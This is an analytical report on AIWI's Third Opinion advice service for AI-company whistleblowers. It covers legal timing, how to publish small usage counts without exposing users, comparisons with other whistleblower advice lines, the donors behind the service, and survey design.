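Insiders who consult a lawyer late may already have complained to a colleague whom the law doesn't recognise as a recipient of reports, copied files they had no right to take, or written to a friend from a work laptop. They may also have signed an exit agreement that limits what they can say. A lawyer can't undo any of this. Some retaliation claims have deadlines of only a few weeks or months, so an insider who waits to see whether things improve at work may lose the right to sue.

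Psst likewise asks people to come as early as possible because it is easier to reduce the risks before they have acted. An insider who comes early can still choose whether to tell a manager, go to a regulator or say nothing, and can word any report to meet the legal conditions for protection.

Someone who has already spoken publicly has fewer choices. The employer knows or can soon find out who spoke, and its lawyers can compare every later statement with the first. The American trade-secret immunity doesn't cover telling a secret to a newspaper, even if the insider later reports the same thing to a regulator. EU law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public was in imminent danger. An insider who went public without first reporting to the authorities can't meet the first of these conditions by reporting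 afterwards.

Contracts can also restrict a person long after the first disclosure. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical book about the company, now called Meta. Transformer reported that Meta then enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book. When she appeared on stage in London in late 2025, she stayed silent and let her fellow speaker answer whenever the conversation came near the subject of Facebook.

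LASST accepts people after they have made a disclosure, and The Signals Network and Psst can help with security and the media as well as the law. A lawyer's first job for these insiders is usually to limit the damage, for instance by stopping further interviews until someone has read the contract. Third Opinion has less to offer them because it asks for concerns that aren't yet public.

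## How much these services are used

AIWI doesn't appear to have published how many people have used Third Opinion. Almost two years after the launch, its website and newsletter seem to give no count of questions, experts or outcomes. A figure might appear in the annual reports that AIWI's host association, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, files with the German parliament's lobby register. *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025* lists AIWI among the association's main areas of work. The previous year's report, *Rechenschaftsbericht und Jahresabschluss 2024*, described the project as an anonymous platform where AI employees can report wrongdoing and discuss ethical concerns with experts in confidence. But AIWI says Third Opinion isn't for reporting, so a count from the association might mix questions with reports.

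Transformer reported in December 2025 that Koch, of AIWI, was asking AI companies to publish how often employees use their internal whistleblowing channels and how the companies resolve the concerns. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz hoped they would also publish response times, complaints of retaliation and user satisfaction. The same figures would be useful for AIWI's own service, Third Opinion, but its numbers are probably so small that publishing them would be risky.

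### What a small number can reveal

Suppose AIWI announced that it received one question in March, from someone at a frontier AI company. There are only a handful of such companies, so if Nora's employer found traces of the Tor browser on her phone from that month, it would have a much better reason to suspect her. The traces alone would prove little, since people use Tor for many purposes.

A running total can do the same damage. If the website showed 14 questions on 1 March and 15 on 1 April, anyone could work out that someone had asked a question in March. A topic label such as "monitoring" would make it easier to work out who had asked.

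Statistical offices have this problem with tables about small towns or rare diseases, and many hide any count below a fixed minimum. AIWI could similarly publish one range for the whole period since the launch, such as "fewer than 10", updated once a year and without listing topics. The range should include zero, because "between one and nine" would confirm that somebody had asked.

AIWI also promises to delete all data about a question. It could probably keep only a count of the questions without harming anyone, but it should tell insiders if it does.

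Even a rough range for the number of cases would help people decide whether to rely on the service. An insider who read "fewer than 10" would know that the staff had little practice with real cases, and could ask more questions about the procedure before trusting it.

### How many insiders might have a question

Labenz asked Koch how many people would face such a decision before "the singularity", a hypothetical point after which AI advances too fast for people to follow. Koch estimated a few thousand, counting insiders close enough to the core work to notice the gravest problems, such as a loss of control over a model. He guessed there would be dozens of critical cases, depending on how much time is left. Labenz had arrived at a similar number, but neither explained how he reached it. Their agreement adds little evidence because Labenz had been helping AIWI for six months.

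If "dozens" means 36 cases over six years, that is six a year among 3,000 insiders, or one per 500. Third Opinion also accepts smaller concerns, which would add to its workload, but some critical cases will be so obvious that nobody needs a second opinion.

Leaks to the press suggest that quite a few people are worried. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a page of case studies, tracks 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026 and classes 16 of them as AI safety concerns. Seven of the 16 are about OpenAI and six are about xAI. In one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers spoke about users' requests for child sexual abuse material.

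Some of the 16 cases hardly involve company insiders, including one whose main source was a former Pentagon contracting official. Still, in a single year, dozens of people at AI companies were willing to share concerns with a journalist. The eight people who knew about OpenAI's testing could have asked experts a good threshold question, such as how long tests of a new model should take. It isn't known whether any of them wanted advice first.

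### Advice services in other fields

Protect, a British charity founded in 1993 as Public Concern at Work, runs the best-known advice line for whistleblowers. Its legally trained advisers give free, confidential advice to roughly 3,000 people a year on whether a concern is in the public interest, whom to tell and how the law protects them.

Many callers are well past the stage at which Third Opinion hopes to meet insiders. In a 2019 study of 868 cases from the advice line, Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that people generally tried at least twice to raise their concern inside the organisation before going outside it, if they went outside at all. With each attempt, they tended to look for someone more independent.

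The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, a public body that opened in 2016, has a department that advises people who suspect wrongdoing at work. It handles hundreds of requests a year. The advisers are separate from the authority's investigators and need the person's consent to share information with them. After getting advice, the person can report to the employer or another authority, or ask the investigators to take the case.

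Germany's federal reporting office also advises people who are still considering a report. In its report to the Bundestag, the German parliament, the office covers this advice separately from the reports it receives. It also lists how many reports led to an internal investigation, to a criminal investigation or court case, or to a referral to another authority. AIWI could use similar categories if it ever had enough cases to publish the figures safely.

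Engineers once had a service closer to Third Opinion. In 1996 the ethics committee of the IEEE, a professional association for electrical and electronics engineers, opened a hotline for engineers with ethical problems at work. The advisers were committee volunteers, so callers could talk to people who understood their profession. The IEEE's leaders suspended the hotline about a year later, apparently in large part because they feared lawsuits. The association later barred committee members from advising individuals.

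The hotline hardly lasted long enough to produce a yearly figure, and its closure reveals little about demand. But it shows that an advice service can fail because its host is no longer willing to support it. The IEEE's members included managers at companies that engineers might complain about. AIWI doesn't answer to the AI industry in this way, but it depends on a small association and on donors, and a lawsuit could be expensive for both.

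### From British callers to AI insiders

About 34 million people work in the United Kingdom, so Protect hears from roughly 0.9 of every 10,000 workers each year:

3,000 ÷ 34,000,000 ≈ 0.00009

If 3,000 AI insiders asked for advice at the same rate, Third Opinion would receive about 0.26 questions a year, or one every four years. The table compares this estimate with those based on other assumptions. The last column is calculated as if questions arrived independently at a steady rate.

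| Assumption about 3,000 insiders | Questions a year | Chance of no questions in two years |
|---|---|---|
| They ask as often as British workers contact Protect | 0.26 | 59% |
| They ask ten times as often | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| Six have a critical concern each year and all of them ask | 6 | Almost zero |
| Six have a critical concern each year, but only one in ten knows of the service | 0.6 | 30% |

At Protect's rate, Third Opinion would most likely receive no questions in its first two years, so receiving none would be weak evidence that the service had failed. Fifty questions a year would be almost 200 times Protect's rate and a sign of serious trouble in the industry, unless most of the questions were trivial.

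The calculation can't show how many questions there ought to be. Koch's few thousand insiders are on the list because they might see something that could threaten the public, which most British workers never do, so ten times Protect's rate could easily be too low. But Protect accepts concerns about almost any kind of wrongdoing, from theft to unsafe hospitals, and many of its callers have already complained at work. Its rate would be lower if it counted only people who hadn't told anyone yet.

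Protect has had more than 30 years to become known, and people can phone it, whereas Third Opinion asks them to install a special browser and keep a 16-digit code. Some insiders will prefer this because it hides their identity better, but others will give up.

### What a study of 30 whistleblowers adds

Figures about callers don't show what whistleblowers want from an adviser. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at whistleblowers' motives and obstacles in more detail. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's lists of notable whistleblowers, and usually spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

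#### Motives

In 26 of the 30 cases (87%), the whistleblower appeared to have acted at least partly for moral reasons. The evidence in the other four was unclear. At least a third of the whistleblowers also held a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. An adviser therefore shouldn't dismiss a concern just because the person is angry with a manager.

Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case. But they couldn't correct for bias in the lists of whistleblowers they used, because an organisation that defends whistleblowers will probably list people it admires.

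The obstacles are harder to measure. Fear of retaliation held back 13 of the 30, but there wasn't enough evidence to tell for another 12, so the share in the sample could be anywhere from 43% to 83%. Between 40% and 83% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Between 57% and 67% did suffer retaliation.

#### Anonymity

Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it, but two later lost it. Anonymity is more common in AIWI's collection, which has 16 anonymous cases in one year and only six named whistleblowers over nearly a decade.

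The difference probably comes largely from where the researchers looked. A list of famous whistleblowers will include few anonymous ones, while a search of news articles about AI companies will find many unnamed sources. Beri and Baker warn that their figure is unlikely to hold for whistleblowers in general. Neither collection can show what share of undecided insiders would want to ask for advice anonymously.

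#### Advice

Beri and Baker recommend that a future government office for AI whistleblowers consider including an advice body to help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken a rule. Their reasons are that whistleblowers are often under severe stress, which seems to affect their decisions, and that violations of AI rules may be hard to recognise. For example, an employee may not know whether a system will count as high-risk before anyone has used it.

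This is an argument for something like Third Opinion, but the study didn't test whether advice helps. Its sample also includes hardly anyone like Nora. At least 90% of the whistleblowers already knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and the lists include only people whose reports succeeded. They leave out insiders who asked an expert, learned that their concern was harmless and went back to work, as well as those who were wrongly reassured and stayed silent.

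At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, and half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation. If AI insiders also take months to decide, many could wait a few weeks for an expert's answer. AIWI found that three of its six named whistleblowers are known to have had legal support, and warns that this is probably an undercount.

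### Who pays for a service with few users

Labenz told Koch that AIWI is in a strange position, because nobody would ever call if everything went well. The service might even help things go well, if executives behave better knowing that their staff have somewhere to turn. Koch replied that AIWI wanted to be ready, and wasn't aiming for either 1,000 whistleblowers or none.

An advice service can be useful even when few people use it, so a low count doesn't show that it has failed. But the same argument could be used to excuse almost any result. AIWI could test its service by sending invented questions through the whole procedure and publishing how long the answers took, which wouldn't put anyone's anonymity at risk.

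Donors have so far paid to keep these services available without a public figure for how much they are used. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a recommended grant of $251,000 from Jaan Tallinn to OAISIS, as AIWI was then called, with Whistleblower-Netzwerk as the receiving charity. The fund warns that some recommendations may never become grants. The money is for general support, so it can also cover campaigns and surveys.

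The same round recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's project, and $150,000 for LASST. An insider who consults all three to get independent views may therefore be talking to organisations that share a donor. Because Tallinn has also invested in Anthropic, people who work there or at a competitor might want to know about his support before asking AIWI a question. Nothing suggests that he influences the advice, but insiders could judge this better if AIWI's website named its donors.

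Labenz was one of six people who evaluated applications in the fund's main track, which recommended $197,000 of the money for OAISIS. He has also helped AIWI raise funds. The announcement gives only each track's total, so it doesn't show how he rated the application or whether he recused himself.

The Bundestag's lobby register (2026) lists a contribution from the National Philanthropic Trust UK that the association may spend only on AIWI. The trust manages charitable giving for others, so this could be additional funding or Tallinn's grant passed through the trust. The association received at most €10,000 in membership fees in 2025, which wouldn't pay for much of AIWI's work.

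### Four reasons for a low count

If AIWI did publish a figure and it was six questions in a year, any of the four hypothetical situations in the table could have produced it.

| Number of insiders who... | Few problems | Good internal channels | Little awareness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work close to the core of frontier AI | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Had a serious doubt during the year | 30 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
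| Couldn't settle it inside the company | 12 | 12 | 120 | 120 |
| Had also heard of Third Opinion | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| Asked a question | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

AIWI can see only the figures in the last row. Just six people with an unresolved doubt didn't ask in the first two situations, compared with 114 in each of the other two. Publicity would help most of these people if they don't know about the service, but would do almost nothing if they are afraid to use it. The table leaves out insiders who ask a friend or a lawyer instead, which would be a fifth reason for a low count.

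The leaks to journalists make it hard to believe that there are few problems, but they reveal little about how well internal channels work. The companies could show this by publishing the statistics Koch wants. OpenAI hadn't committed to doing so when Transformer asked about this in 2025.

The best evidence is about awareness. Over 90% of respondents to AIWI's 2025 survey couldn't name a single support organisation. New programmes tend to start slowly. Beri and Baker suspect that poor publicity held back the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme in its early years. It received about 3,000 tips in its first full year and about 25,000 in 2024. But more than half of the 2024 tips came from two people, so the number of people using the programme grew much less than the number of tips. AIWI would similarly overstate how many people use its service if it counted follow-up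 questions as new ones.

Fear may also discourage use, especially since OpenAI's dismissals in 2026. In an earlier case described by Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues can't tell who is right, and some may decide it's safer not to object.

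#### The cease-and-desist letter

Koch told Transformer that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. He said AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began, had expected such a reaction and was comfortable with its legal position. He wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

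The letter was about the campaign, in which AIWI had approached employees, not about Third Opinion. Only Koch's account is public. Some insiders who hear of the letter may conclude that their employer would punish any contact with AIWI, while others may learn from it that AIWI exists. The letter is some evidence of hostility at one company, but it can't show whether people there have stopped asking questions.

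#### What AIWI's newer survey could measure

AIWI's survey with Coventry University could provide data for several rows of the table. AIWI asks employees of six companies which concerns they could imagine raising, what stops them, how concerns are evaluated and which channels they would use. The core part takes five minutes and an optional second part takes ten. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI says it won't compare or rank the companies.

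The survey results don't appear to be out yet. In July 2026, AIWI's *Research and News* page listed eight publications, the latest from 7 July, and the survey page still showed the report as forthcoming.

The survey may miss the most fearful people. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", but says further down the page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. AIWI may, for example, be distinguishing technical data from the pattern of answers. But a careful insider might still notice the contradiction and close the page, and the results would then understate fear.

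Four questions would be enough to tell the situations in the table apart:

- Have you had a serious doubt about your company's work in the past year?
- If so, did you settle it inside the company?
- Had you heard of Third Opinion before this survey?
- If you had heard of it and still had a doubt, why didn't you ask?

For the third question, AIWI should add an invented service to the list. If 5% of respondents claim to know the invented service, a result of 8% for Third Opinion would be weak evidence that respondents know it. AIWI should also report separately on people who came to the survey through its own network, because they are more likely to have heard of Third Opinion.

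If Third Opinion averaged three questions a year, chance alone would produce six or more in about one year in 12. Even if a publicity campaign succeeded and questions doubled, AIWI wouldn't know whether the campaign was the reason. Surveying a few hundred insiders before and after the campaign would give a clearer answer much sooner, if that many were willing to respond.
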